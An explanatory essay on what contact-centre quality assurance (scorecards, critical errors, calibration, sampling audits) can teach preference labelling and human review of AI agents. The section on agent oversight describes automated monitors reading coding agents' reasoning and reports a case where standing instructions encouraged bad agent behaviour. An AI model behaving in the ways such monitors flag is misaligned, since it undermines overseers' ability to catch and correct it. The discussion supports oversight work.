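# What outsourcing quality control can teach preference data and human oversight of AI

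## The two kinds of work and how they are checked

In business process outsourcing (BPO), a client contracts another company to run a routine operation, such as customer service or content moderation. The client sees very little of the work. If a bank hires a firm in another country to answer its phones, the bank's managers will hear a handful of the calls at most. They rely on quality assurance (QA) to learn how the rest went. QA means systematically checking work against a written standard and using the results to correct the work, the workers or the instructions.

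AI developers, too, now pay people to compare model outputs on a large scale, and they train models on the choices. They also need people to review what AI systems do in operation. Both kinds of work depend heavily on quick judgements by people who may be tired, careless, badly briefed or of a different opinion. Contact-centre managers have about three decades of documented practice in handling such judgements, and some of it should carry over.

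### An outsourced contact centre

The contracts for the telephone help line of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, show the usual parts of an outsourced help line. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, described the contracts in 2008. The client was a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), and one company answered the calls. CMS evaluated that company three times a year and could award all, part or none of an additional fee. Up to 15% of the fee depended on fixed standards such as average waiting time, up to 45% mostly on looser targets such as call length, and up to 40% on management, finances and compliance with the contract. A separate contract covered training, the workers' scripts and the evaluation of calls, so CMS did not have to rely on the phone company's opinion of its own work.

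In a call centre, workers take the calls, and each team leader manages a group of workers. Auditors, whom outsourcing firms call QA analysts, listen to recordings and fill in a scorecard, giving a mark for each thing the worker should have done. The client treats the resulting score as evidence that the contractor is delivering the service, and the team leader uses it to coach the worker.

GAO reported that from January 2005, contractors running other Medicare call centres had to monitor five calls per worker per month. CMS's *Quality Call Monitoring Tool* gave separate results for privacy, skill in dealing with the caller, and knowledge, with privacy marked as pass or fail. At least 90% of workers had to reach the expected level on each, or 93% for a newer class of contractor. Separate results are useful because a courteous worker who gives wrong answers can still get a respectable average.

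Some failures are the client's fault, because the client writes the refund policy and chooses the software. The international standard for contact centres has a separate part for the organisations that hire them, which BSI publishes in Britain as *Customer contact centres* (2017). An AI developer that sends out vague labelling instructions is like a client with a bad refund policy, because checking the workers won't fix either problem.

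The auditor's job is also changing. According to *AI Quality Monitoring in Contact Centers* (McNair and Webber, 2026), software now scores every call in most large contact centres, whereas older programmes often covered 2 to 5% of calls. McNair and Webber add that customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved often look much the same as before. They work for a consultancy that sells help with this problem, so some caution is warranted, though the observation is unflattering to the industry.

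### The COPC standard and the 2022 survey

That consultancy is COPC Inc., an American company that advises, trains and certifies contact centres. A group of industry managers wrote its standard in 1996, setting out how to run a call centre and measure its performance. COPC's *Celebrating 30 Years of CX Transformation & Innovation* dates the first certification to 1997. By COPC's count, thousands of organisations have since been certified to the standard.

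The current version, Release 8.0, came out in February 2026 and has one set of requirements for human staff and AI systems that serve customers. If people or technology make frequent errors, the operator must take them off the work until the cause is dealt with, according to COPC's *Key Updates at a glance*. So the outsourcing industry has already begun to apply its quality rules to AI, at least on paper.

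COPC also publishes the most useful figures on how such operations staff their quality checks. Its *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022) draws on questionnaires completed by more than 900 customer-experience executives between September and December 2021. They worked for in-house centres and outsourcing firms on every inhabited continent, in industries including insurance and transport.

The respondents are managers describing their own operations to COPC, a firm that certifies such operations and sells them training. COPC gives no response rate, and a few of its numbers are inconsistent. For example, the share of organisations that analyse their results for common errors is 95% on the summary page and 90% on the chart. About 60% of the executives said they solve more than 60% of customers' problems at first contact, but COPC's research among customers found a rate of 46% for phone calls.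 COPC itself calls the executives' self-reported figures inflated.

Headcounts are probably more reliable, since a manager can look them up. A typical outsourced centre has one QA auditor for every 54 workers and one team leader for every 16. These ratios vary widely; some centres have a team leader for every 10 workers, and at least one has a team leader for every 50. At the old Medicare figure of five calls per worker per month, an auditor with 54 workers would score 270 calls a month, or about 13 per working day, which is feasible but leaves little time for other work.

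Auditors and team leaders share the checking in 52% of the organisations. An independent internal team does it in 32%, and team leaders do it alone in 14%. Only 2% use an outside team, so the Medicare arrangement is rare.

### Preference labels and the reward model

The first AI workflow begins with a prompt, which is a question or instruction to a language model. The model produces two responses, and a worker, here an annotator, reads both and marks the better one. That mark is a preference label, and a large collection of them is preference data. A developer uses the data to train a reward model, a second model that outputs only a score for a response to a given prompt. The developer then trains the original model to produce responses that score highly. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes the labelled data set as the source of the signal in all such training. Some methods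 skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but they need the same labels.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. In words: the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses and $r$ for the score,

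$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 points gives about 88%, and a gap of 4 gives about 98%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. If they chose $y_1$ over $y_2$, the score of $y_1$ goes up relative to $y_2$. The formula doesn't distinguish a careless click from a considered judgement, so both move the scores by the same rule.

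Cai and Li interpret the probability as the share of all people who would prefer the first response. A 70–30 split then reflects a real difference in people's preferences, and an annotator in the 30% has made no mistake. A contact-centre scorecard makes little allowance for disagreement that isn't a mistake.

Annotators also sit where contact-centre agents do on an organisation chart, at the bottom, under a team leader and an auditor, but they do the auditor's job of judging work that someone or something else produced. The closest precedents for checking annotators may therefore be the ways outsourcing firms keep their auditors consistent with one another, more than the ways they supervise agents.

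*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide from the financial data company Bloomberg, describes three kinds of workforce. Crowd workers on online platforms are cheap and can start quickly, but managers can hardly supervise them individually. Vendors supply workers who are under confidentiality agreements and whom the client can monitor closely; this is outsourcing in the ordinary sense. Full-time employees do the complex or legally restricted work.

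By 2026 a fourth source, the marketplace for experts, had grown large. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the firms that supply programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to developers such as OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages roughly $130 each per day, so most presumably work short days or earn far less than the top rate. Ordinary users also contribute labels when they pick the better of two chatbot answers.

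### Oversight of AI agents

In the second workflow, people review an AI agent's work instead of making comparisons. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. An automated monitor, usually another AI model, scans the record of the agent's work and flags whatever looks wrong. A reviewer then examines the flagged item and decides whether there is a problem and what to do about it.

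OpenAI checks its internal coding agents this way. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor has access to the full session, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use, and only sessions that appear problematic go to people. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, a secondary account, identifies the reviewers as OpenAI's own safety oversight and security response staff, who are a different group from the annotators on the marketplaces.

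Contact centres with speech software now work in a similar way. The software checks every call, and people do the remaining checks. The reviewer's job is harder in one respect, because a reviewer sees only the sessions the monitor flags and learns nothing directly about the rest, whereas an auditor who scores random calls sees mostly ordinary work.

### One score, three purposes

Managers check work to estimate its overall quality, to correct the pieces that came out wrong, and to change how people work from then on. These purposes call for different checks, so a single score won't serve all three. An estimate needs a representative selection of work. Correction needs a search for errors, which produces an unrepresentative selection. Coaching needs detail about one person's habits, and a team leader might reasonably pick that person's longest or angriest calls. Averaging the scores from those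 calls will make the call centre look worse than it is.

COPC (2024), in a training manual for contact-centre managers, splits the job accordingly. QA staff check a representative sample of calls to measure the operation. Team leaders select calls by risk and check them to coach workers. They prepare, share what they observed, agree on a plan, follow up and track whether performance improves. The manual warns leaders against giving an individual a quality score based on fewer than about 250 checks, which would take more than four years at five calls a month. By this standard, the individual scores that many centres give are close to noise, and leaders would do better to discuss the calls themselves.

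The Medicare help line shows how judging individual workers can crowd out finding the errors they share. GAO reported that its staff placed 420 test calls in 2004 and got accurate answers on 61% of them, inaccurate answers on 29%, and no answer at the time on the rest. A contractor was already monitoring accuracy for CMS, but GAO found that most of this monitoring judged individual workers and that nobody systematically tracked which questions the workers as a group got wrong. Two smaller studies that did look at specific questions found faults in scripts and training. By 2006, GAO noted, the contractors were reviewing monthly data on the topics workers most often needed help with and covering those topics in training.

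OpenAI's reviewers similarly found that, in one case, the wording of the developer's standing instructions to the agent had encouraged the bad behaviour. Counting the agent's failures alone would not have revealed this cause. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, and IT Brief UK reports that similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

The kinds of work differ most in how far errors can be corrected. A phone call is over by the time an auditor hears it, so the most a call centre can do is ring the customer back. With labels, Tseng and colleagues recommend tools that let managers remove or replace bad ones before anybody uses the data. Finding errors is therefore much more valuable in annotation than in customer service. AI oversight falls between the two. According to LLMBase, OpenAI's monitor reviews sessions within 30 minutes of their end, when it is too late to prevent damage but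 some kinds can still be undone.

### Accuracy, reliability and validity

Whatever the purpose, checking judgements requires a definition of a good one, which can involve three distinct qualities. Accuracy is the share of judgements that match a reference answer. Reliability is how consistently an item gets the same judgement from different people, or from the same person at different times. Validity is whether a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. Tseng and colleagues treat validity and accuracy as the same thing, which works when the reference answer is beyond dispute. The reference answer for a preference label is often open to dispute, so the two need to be kept separate.

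Reliability is the easiest to measure, since it needs only two people and no reference answer. The simplest measure is percent agreement: give two raters the same items and count how often they match. Its weakness is that people who guess will also match some of the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators choose between response A and response B and agree on 73% of the pairs. If each picks A half of the time, they would agree on 50% by chance (both A a quarter of the time, both B another quarter). Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46, which means their agreement is a little less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

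Estimating annotators' accuracy from how often they agree requires assumptions. If every pair had a right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, two annotators who were each right 84% of the time would agree on about 73% of pairs. If they shared a misunderstanding of the instructions, they could agree that often and be right much less often.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one answer is much more common than the other, as it is in most audits and nearly all oversight. If two auditors each pass 95% of calls, chance agreement is 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. The auditors agree on most of the good calls but seldom on which calls are bad. Projects with more than two raters, or with gaps in who rated what, often use a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

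No agreement statistic can establish validity. McNair and Webber describe a worker who correctly follows policy by refusing a customer's refund request, then documents the call. Many scorecards would count the issue as resolved, and any number of auditors would agree, even though the customer still has no refund. If the scorecard is meant to measure whether customers get their problems solved, its result is not valid, even though it is reliable and accurate against the written standard.

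Contact centres can compare their QA scores with outside evidence, and 75% of the executives in COPC's survey said that their organisations examine how QA results relate to customer satisfaction. For preference data, the closest equivalent to the customer is the user who typed the prompt. Cai and Li consider users the best judges of answers to their own questions, since hired annotators may not know the subject. But users have no incentive to choose carefully, and their reliability is harder to check than that of annotators because a developer cannot slip test questions into their conversations or ask them to label the same pair twice.

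## Written standards and calibration sessions

A contact centre's written standard is usually a scorecard, and whoever writes it has to decide which mistakes are bad enough that one on its own fails the call, however well the rest of it went. COPC calls these critical errors. A clumsy greeting, for example, is a non-critical error.

### Critical errors and the weighted total

COPC sorts critical errors by who bears the consequences. A customer critical error leaves the caller with a wrong answer or an unsolved problem. A business critical error hurts the company, for example through what the trade magazine APAC CIO Outlook calls an unnecessary loss of revenue. A compliance critical error breaks a law or regulation and could make the company liable. For each type of error, the centre reports the share of checked calls without one.

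The classes are kept apart partly because the interests behind them conflict. A worker who grants a refund against company policy helps the customer at the company's expense, and a single figure would combine the two effects. The classes also need different fixes. Coaching may help a worker who forgets to read out a legal notice, but it can't change a bad refund policy. Release 7.0 of COPC's standard, which COPC cites in its 2022 survey report, required centres to assess the three classes separately. In the survey, COPC found that 74% of the executives' organisations measured all three.

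The alternative is to give each item some points and add them up. The invented scorecard below has a pass mark of 85.

| Item | Class | Points | Call 1 | Call 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greets the caller and gives a name | Non-critical | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Checks the caller's identity | Compliance | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gives the correct answer | Customer | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Applies the correct charge | Business | 20 | 20 | 20 |
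| Stays courteous | Non-critical | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Offers further help before closing | Non-critical | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **90** | **75** |

In call 1, the worker discusses an account without checking who is on the line, and the call passes with 90 points. In call 2, the worker is abrupt at the start and end but does everything important correctly, and the call fails. Under critical-error scoring, call 1 fails and call 2 passes. Giving the identity check more points would help, but as long as a call can lose those points and still pass, a worker can break the law and make up the score by being polite.

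COPC also publishes average accuracies from its certification work. If the figures on its chart are in the same order as the labels, the averages are 90% for customer critical errors, 98% for compliance and 86% for business. This order is plausible because a quiz in COPC's training manual also gives a higher benchmark for compliance (98%) than for customer and business accuracy (95% each). The averages imply that between 74% and 86% of calls have no critical error of any class, depending on how often errors of different classes occur on the same call. So roughly one call in five fails even in centres that have gone through certification, which are presumably better than most.

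COPC's case study *Linking Quality Results to Actual Business Outcomes* describes an inflated overall score at an unnamed financial services company. The company's own quality programme gave an overall score of 89%, but customers were much less satisfied than that suggested. When COPC redesigned the form and rescored a sample of calls, the overall score fell to 15%. Customer accuracy fell from 90% to 56% and business accuracy from 88% to 18%, while compliance fell only from 98% to 95%. The new scores also agreed better with the company's customer survey on the share of problems solved at first contact, which was 68% on the redesigned form, 71% in the survey and 96% in the original scores.

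This case is marketing material about one client, and it gives the company's original business score as 88% in one place and 96% in another. COPC also made the important items critical at the same time as it began counting a problem as unsolved even when the worker was not at fault, so the case does not show how much of the fall from 89% to 15% came from each change. These weaknesses still do not easily explain the comparison with the customer survey.

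### Preference guidelines and expert rubrics

A preference label has the same weakness as the weighted total, except that the annotator does the weighting privately. Suppose one response curtly gives the right dose of a medicine, and the other gives a wrong dose in a friendly, well-organised answer. If an annotator picks the friendly answer, the label is the same whether they missed the error or noticed it and thought it minor.

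The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common forms of this problem: longer answers look more helpful than they are, and annotators prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Its remedies include fact-checking, the use of experts and separate labels for style, all of which amount to splitting up the single judgement.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) gives a clear example of this merging in an experiment on ways of recording preferences. The criteria for document summaries were factual accuracy, conciseness and completeness. One group of annotators simply chose between two summaries, so they had to weigh a short summary with an invented fact directly against a long, accurate one. A second group used a five-point scale. A third used a format that also records hesitation, and agreement in that group was on average 17.9% higher than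 in the first. Each group had only five annotators, so some of the difference may be due to who was in it. Even when hesitation is recorded, the developer still can't tell whether the annotator was unsure about the facts or about the length.

Rubrics written by experts can separate these things. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, studied whether chatbots' answers to people with mental-health problems encourage them to think for themselves or to depend on the chatbot. Three clinical experts wrote a 20-item rubric. Five items describe the user's message and ten grade the response, for example on how accurate its empathy is. The other five are yes-or-no flags, including one for validation that may reinforce harmful beliefs or behaviour. Reviewers with clinical training also highlighted the words that justified each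 score.

But the rubric's headline index recombines the parts by averaging four components with equal weight. One component is the share of the five flags that a response triggers, so a single flag adds only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that reinforces a harmful belief can therefore score better than a harmless one that is bossy and off topic. On single messages, all five models scored between 0.52 and 0.61, and Badawi and colleagues point out that similar totals hide different behaviour. They also publish the component scores. A contact centre that followed COPC would fail any response with a harmful flag, whatever its other scores.

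However, critical items can be harder to score than others. After training, the reviewers matched the experts on 87% of the items about the user's message and 78% of those about the response, but on only 73% of the flags. Some of that gap may exist only because the researchers counted near misses as matches on six of the graded items. Still, a developer who lets a single flag decide a comparison needs to know how well people can apply it.

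For preference data, the most natural use of critical errors would be to ask whether each response contains a serious factual or safety error before asking which response is better. The guideline could include a rule that a response with a critical error cannot beat one without. This would settle the case of the wrong dose, but it would do little for comparisons between two correct answers that differ in tone, which are a large part of what developers want preference labels for.

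The wording of each item is a separate difficulty. *Calibration Chaos*, from the contact-centre trade body ICMI, says that vague scorecard lines lead auditors to grade on gut feeling. It recommends defining good and poor performance on every line, with recordings or transcripts as examples. But *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation*, by Greene (2021) of the software company Adobe, marks down annotation firms that insist on guidelines for every eventuality, because each extra rule gives annotators more to remember and the guidelines never cover everything. Greene also wants firms to keep training material separate from the instructions. That allows a reasonable compromise in which annotators have a short standard they can remember and a larger collection of examples for training.

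### A calibration session step by step

Two people will interpret parts of a written standard differently, however well it is worded. A calibration session is meant to find and settle those differences. The procedure is much the same across contact centres and needs little adaptation for annotators.

A calibration session starts with a leader choosing the items. *Call Calibration* (Beres, 2012), a guide for US government contact centres, suggests five or six recordings for a session of at least an hour. Calls picked at random would mostly be easy to score, so it makes sense to pick ones that involve the disputed lines of the scorecard. Choosing examples for annotators takes more care, because the examples can change their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) deals with labels that depend partly on what annotators believe the AI system can do. Showing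 them its behaviour beforehand can therefore shift their choices. The paper counts this as truthful calibration if the examples represent what the system does, and as manipulation if someone has picked them to hide its failures. A leader who chooses unusually difficult examples should at least tell the annotators so.

Next, everyone scores the items alone, including the "gauge", COPC's term for the expert or group of experts in that line of business whose scores serve as the reference answer. 8x8, which sells contact-centre software, advises sending out the recordings before the meeting. Some leaders would prefer to have everyone listen together at the meeting, which saves preparation but makes it hard to know what each auditor would have said without hearing the others.

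The leader then compares the scores with the reference one attribute, or scorecard line, at a time. *Call Calibration* gives beginners a looser target of overall scores within five points of each other, or 10%, with the gap narrowing over later sessions. But total scores can agree by accident. On the invented scorecard above, an auditor who takes off 10 points for the greeting and another who takes off 10 for the identity check would both arrive at 90 and meet the target, even though they disagree about whether the worker broke the law.

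In the discussion, a facilitator asks people to explain their scores and keeps the conversation on what happened during the call. *Call Calibration* treats a shared understanding of the criteria as more important than agreement on the final score. It also has a sensible rule against settling a question just because everyone is tired of discussing it.

Sometimes the discussion shows that the auditors read an item carefully and that it supports two readings. The leader then has to amend the standard and circulate the decision, or the auditors will have the same argument next month. In annotation, changing an instruction also splits the data set into labels made before the change and labels made after it. Greene gives top marks to firms that number the versions of their instructions and deliver each label with the version that applied when the annotator made it. Greene considers it unacceptable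 to change the instructions without the client's agreement, or to rush to full scale before a trial has shown that people apply them consistently.

Finally, the auditors score new items alone, and the leader checks whether they have moved closer to the reference. Without this step, the centre can't tell whether the session worked. Klein's *Inter-Rater Reliability Training Exercises for CATI Supervisors* describes a full cycle at the University of Wisconsin Survey Center, where 15 raters check telephone interviewers. Each quarter begins with a test that everyone scores independently. The whole group then discusses a recorded interview, pairs of raters score live interviews together, and a second test shows whether reliability has improved. The raters liked the new cycle, but Klein gives no scores from before and after its introduction.

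COPC's standard (Release 7.0) required centres to calibrate all call checkers at least once a quarter. The method had to be quantitative and compare each attribute with a reference. Software that checks calls had to be calibrated as well. In COPC's survey, 89% of executives said their organisations had a calibration process. Monthly sessions were the most common (51%), followed by weekly ones (27%).

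When COPC asked how well the process worked, 76% of the executives called it effective and another 10% very effective. These are only opinions. The questions about calibration didn't establish how many centres used a reference answer or retested their auditors afterwards, and without those an executive has little basis for judging whether the process works.

### Attribute agreement analysis

Manufacturers test people who make pass-or-fail judgements with a standard method called attribute agreement analysis. The car industry's measurement manual (AIAG, 2010) covers these judgements as well as measurements made with instruments. *Example of an Attribute Gauge Chart* (2026), from the statistical software maker JMP, shows the usual design, in which three inspectors each judge the same 50 parts three times, and someone has already established which parts are good.

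The design shows whether each inspector gives the same part the same verdict every time, whether the inspectors agree with one another, and whether they agree with the reference. An inspector who contradicts themselves may be tired or guessing. If inspectors are each consistent but disagree with one another, they probably understand the standard differently.

A contact centre can do the same with recordings. Imagine that three auditors each score 20 calls twice, some weeks apart, on whether the worker solved the customer's problem. For the reference, the centre rings the customers back and finds that 12 had their problem solved and 8 did not. In 5 of those 8 calls, the worker followed policy by refusing a refund. All three auditors mark these calls as solved both times, because the worker did everything right. On the other 15 calls, auditor A makes no mistakes, auditor B changes their mind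 about one call, and auditor C gets a different one wrong both times.

| Comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict both times | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Matches the reference both times | 75% | 70% | 70% |

All three auditors agree with one another in both rounds on 18 of the 20 calls. In the first round, the kappa between A and C is 0.83, which would please most managers, but the kappa between A and the reference is only 0.42. A found three of the eight customers who still had a problem.

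More discussion among these auditors would not help, because their scores already agree. 8x8 recommends spending the meeting only on differences between scores, which is efficient if the reference score is included. If the auditors compare only their own scores, they will not discuss the five refused refunds.

The same thing can happen with preference labels. If a whole team has learned to treat a long list of points as thorough, its members will agree about padded answers, and a dashboard that tracks only their agreement will show no problem. Greene rates firms as poor if simple agreement between annotators is their only check on the data.

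The analysis is only as good as the reference. In the example, the customers could say whether they still had a problem. For most preference labels, the reference is the judgement of another person or a panel, and experts disagree too. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, Raczynski (2014) kept the experts' independent scores for each essay as well as the score they agreed on, so he could use the spread of the independent scores to measure how hard the essay was. Annotation teams could do the same with little extra work. An annotator who misses a reference answer has probably made a mistake if the experts were unanimous, but the miss means much less if they disagreed.

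### Whether training makes raters more accurate

The best-studied method is frame-of-reference training, which psychologists developed for managers who rate employees. The trainer explains each attribute and shows examples of good and bad performance. The raters then practise on examples and see how their scores compare with an expert's. A calibration session with a gauge is close to this. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review and concluded that the training improves accuracy.

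The trial most relevant to annotation compared training with reading the guidelines alone. Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, randomly assigned 36 physiotherapists who had never assessed students' clinical skills. One group had two 90-minute online training sessions, and the other only studied the rubric. The trained group agreed more closely with the correct scores immediately afterwards, and still did at a follow-up within the month-long trial. An annotation firm that gives new workers only written guidelines is giving them roughly what the control group had.

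Other medical trials have been less encouraging:

- Weitz and colleagues (2014), whose study appears in the review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, had 21 physicians score videos of 242 medical students. Some of the physicians had first attended a 90-minute workshop, where they scored four videos and discussed them. The workshop had no measurable effect on accuracy, though those who attended became stricter.
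- Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or none and asked them to rate trainees' stitching and knot-tying. Training had no significant effect.
- In a trial with 44 surgeons, which *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes, a longer version of the training produced 88% accuracy and a shorter version 80%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial may have been too small to detect a real one.

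Experience may explain the difference. Watari's physiotherapists were new to the task, while surgeons already have firm views about what makes a good knot before any training. If so, calibration should help newly hired annotators more than it helps the lawyers and programmers on the expert marketplaces. But these trials were small and involved a different kind of work, and chance could explain much of the variation between them.

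Raczynski's experiment is larger and deals with written text. He randomly assigned 66 raters on a statewide school writing test in the US to one of two kinds of frame-of-reference training. Some worked through the material at their own pace and met a trainer individually. The rest trained as a group, and an expert led their discussion. All the raters then scored the same 50 essays, and Raczynski counted how often their scores matched the experts'. The two methods were equally effective, although he had expected the group to do better because its members could learn from one another. The self-paced training was cheaper.

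Everybody in that experiment had some training, so it can't show that training works. It does suggest that the group meeting is not the important part. Both methods gave raters access to a trainer who could correct them. That is good news for a firm with thousands of contractors in different time zones, because individual practice with feedback is much easier to arrange than a meeting.

There is less evidence from annotation itself. Badawi and colleagues had seven reviewers score responses before and after a calibration workshop, with about 400 scores per reviewer in each round. Six of the seven moved closer to the experts' answers, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh moved 0.9 points further away, and the researchers dropped that person from the panel, so the reported average gain of 4.6 points covers only the six who improved. The average gain across all seven is 3.8 points.

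The study had no comparison group, so practice alone might have produced some of this gain. The paper is inconsistent about whether both rounds used the same items. If they did, reviewers may have remembered the answers from the workshop, and if not, the second set may have been easier. Chance can also easily move one person's score by a few points. A true effect of a few points seems plausible, but writing the manual, training the reviewers and calibrating them took US$4,000 of the US$10,528 that the project spent on human work.

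*You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) reports on two annotators who sorted statements from supportive conversations into nine categories of psychological defence. They met after each of four practice rounds to review their disagreements and revise the codebook. Their agreement, measured by kappa, went from 0.50 to 0.43, then to 0.64 and 0.67. The dip followed a change in the procedure, which suggests that revising a standard can lower agreement until annotators get used to the new version. Kappa was 0.64 in the main annotation, so most of the gain lasted. But these figures only show how much two people agreed after four rounds of discussion, and there was no reference answer to show whether they were right.

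### Learning or conformity

That last study raises the objection that calibration discussions may teach people to agree without teaching them to judge any better. People who run the sessions take this seriously. Klein notes that group dynamics can keep some raters from participating, and 8x8 warns that louder colleagues may drown out the rest. In a contact centre, the loudest person may also be another participant's boss, and *Call Calibration* asks leaders to make sure people can give their opinions without fear of retribution.

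If conformity were the whole explanation, auditors would agree more with each other after a session but no more with the reference. The workshop in the study by Weitz and colleagues partly fits this pattern, because the physicians became stricter but not more accurate. However, a strict trainer could have had the same effect without group pressure. In Raczynski's study, raters trained in a group were no less accurate than those trained individually, which is evidence against the worst version of the worry, that group training makes raters less accurate. Neither experiment tested conformity directly, because neither compared people who scored before talking with people who talked first.

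The usual safeguard is to have everyone score alone first. This gives the facilitator a record of each person's view before the discussion, so someone can ask about a quiet auditor's dissent. That auditor may still give way once the discussion starts, or copy a confident colleague's habits afterwards. To detect that, a centre needs the second test, with new calls and a reference fixed before the meeting. If the group settles the reference answer during the discussion, conformity can affect the reference too.

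Even a proper second test doesn't rule out that reviewers have simply learned to agree with their trainers. In the mental-health study, the reviewers' answers moved towards those of three experts, two of whom had helped to train them. Managers want that when a question has a right answer, such as whether a worker read out a legal notice or a chatbot gave the right dose. But some annotators prefer a brief answer and others a thorough one, and neither group is mistaken. A calibration session on answer length would replace the annotators' preferences with the trainer's, and the rise in agreement would look like an improvement in quality.

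## Sampling audits and what a sample can show

Even well-calibrated auditors have time to check only a small part of the work. In a sampling audit, they use that part to judge the whole. How much they can conclude depends heavily on how the items were chosen.

### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

In random selection, a computer picks the items, and each item is equally likely to be chosen. The error rate in the sample then differs from the error rate in all the work only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

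In stratified selection, the auditor divides the work into groups and draws at random within each. Suppose a centre took 9,000 billing calls and 1,000 complaints last month. A random sample of 200 calls would include only about 20 complaints, so an auditor who wants to study complaints might take 100 of each. If 5 of the billing calls and 20 of the complaints contain errors, the error rate in the sample is 12.5%. But each billing call in the sample represents 90 calls, and each complaint represents 10. With those weights, the estimated error rate for the whole centre is 6.5%.

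The auditor can calculate the weights only if each call's chance of selection is known. The chances can be unequal, but none can be zero. Select Statistics' *Using Statistical Sampling for Monitoring Call Centre Quality* gives the example of a centre that picks calls only from office hours, when callers may have different questions from those who ring in the evening. Weighting can't correct for this because the sample contains no evening calls.

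Risk-based selection means picking the items most likely to be wrong. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) tried it on HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI developer Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs. For each pair, they measured how much a language model's prediction of the label changed after the model saw similar labelled pairs, and they flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual results. An AI model then audited the labels and found fault with 32.4% of those flagged, compared with 14.9% of a random selection.

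Treating the flagged labels as typical would give an error rate more than twice the estimate from the random sample. We can also use the random sample to estimate how many errors the search missed. If 14.9% of all the labels are wrong, there are about 24,000 wrong labels, and the flagged group contained 2,750 of them, or about 11%. These totals depend on the AI auditor's judgement, which may be unreliable. When Song and colleagues had three AI models judge the same pairs in a smaller audit, all three agreed on only 48% of the pairs. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable because the same auditor judged both.

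In COPC's 2022 survey, 63% of executives said their centres select calls at random, and 25% said they let the auditor choose. The other 12% reported different or mixed methods, such as a random sample plus some targeted listening. COPC's standard (Release 7.0) required an unbiased method. Letting auditors choose seems to conflict with that requirement, because an auditor with 270 calls to score in a month has a reason to pick short ones.

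Centres that choose each worker's calls at random can still misjudge their overall quality. COPC found that 67% of organisations check new workers more often than experienced ones. *A Short Summary of Performance Evaluation for Employees* (Jing, 2010) gives a statistical reason why this is reasonable, which is that new workers' scores vary more, so a reliable estimate takes more calls. But if new workers also make more errors, a plain average of all the checked calls will make the centre look worse than it is.

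About half of the organisations also have auditors sit beside workers during live calls. Most people are presumably more careful when an auditor is watching, so those scores should be used for coaching rather than to estimate the quality of workers' usual calls, even if the day was chosen at random.

### How many items to check

Small samples often contain no errors even when errors are common. If 10% of calls have an error, an auditor who checks five random calls has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding nothing wrong.

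In general, if a share $p$ of the items is wrong, the chance of seeing at least one error among $n$ random items is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of items contain errors, an auditor has to check 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the rate is one in a thousand, the auditor has to check nearly 3,000. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives the approximate number. The same rule works in reverse, so an auditor who checks 100 items and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%.

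These numbers are discouraging for the oversight of AI agents. Serious misbehaviour may be much rarer than one session in a thousand, which is partly why researchers plant problems in the material instead of waiting for real ones.

Estimating an error rate takes a larger sample than finding a single error. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculated margins of error for a batch of 1,000 labels with 5% wrong. At 95% confidence, a sample of 100 gives a margin of about 4 percentage points, so the auditor can say only that the rate is between about 1% and 9%. A sample of 200 reduces the margin to 2.75 points.

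The margin of error depends little on how many items the sample is drawn from. With a 10% error rate, a sample of 300 has a margin of about 3.2 percentage points if it comes from 3,000 items and 3.4 points if it comes from 3 million. A rule such as "check 5% of everything" therefore gives small projects too few checks and very large ones more than they need.

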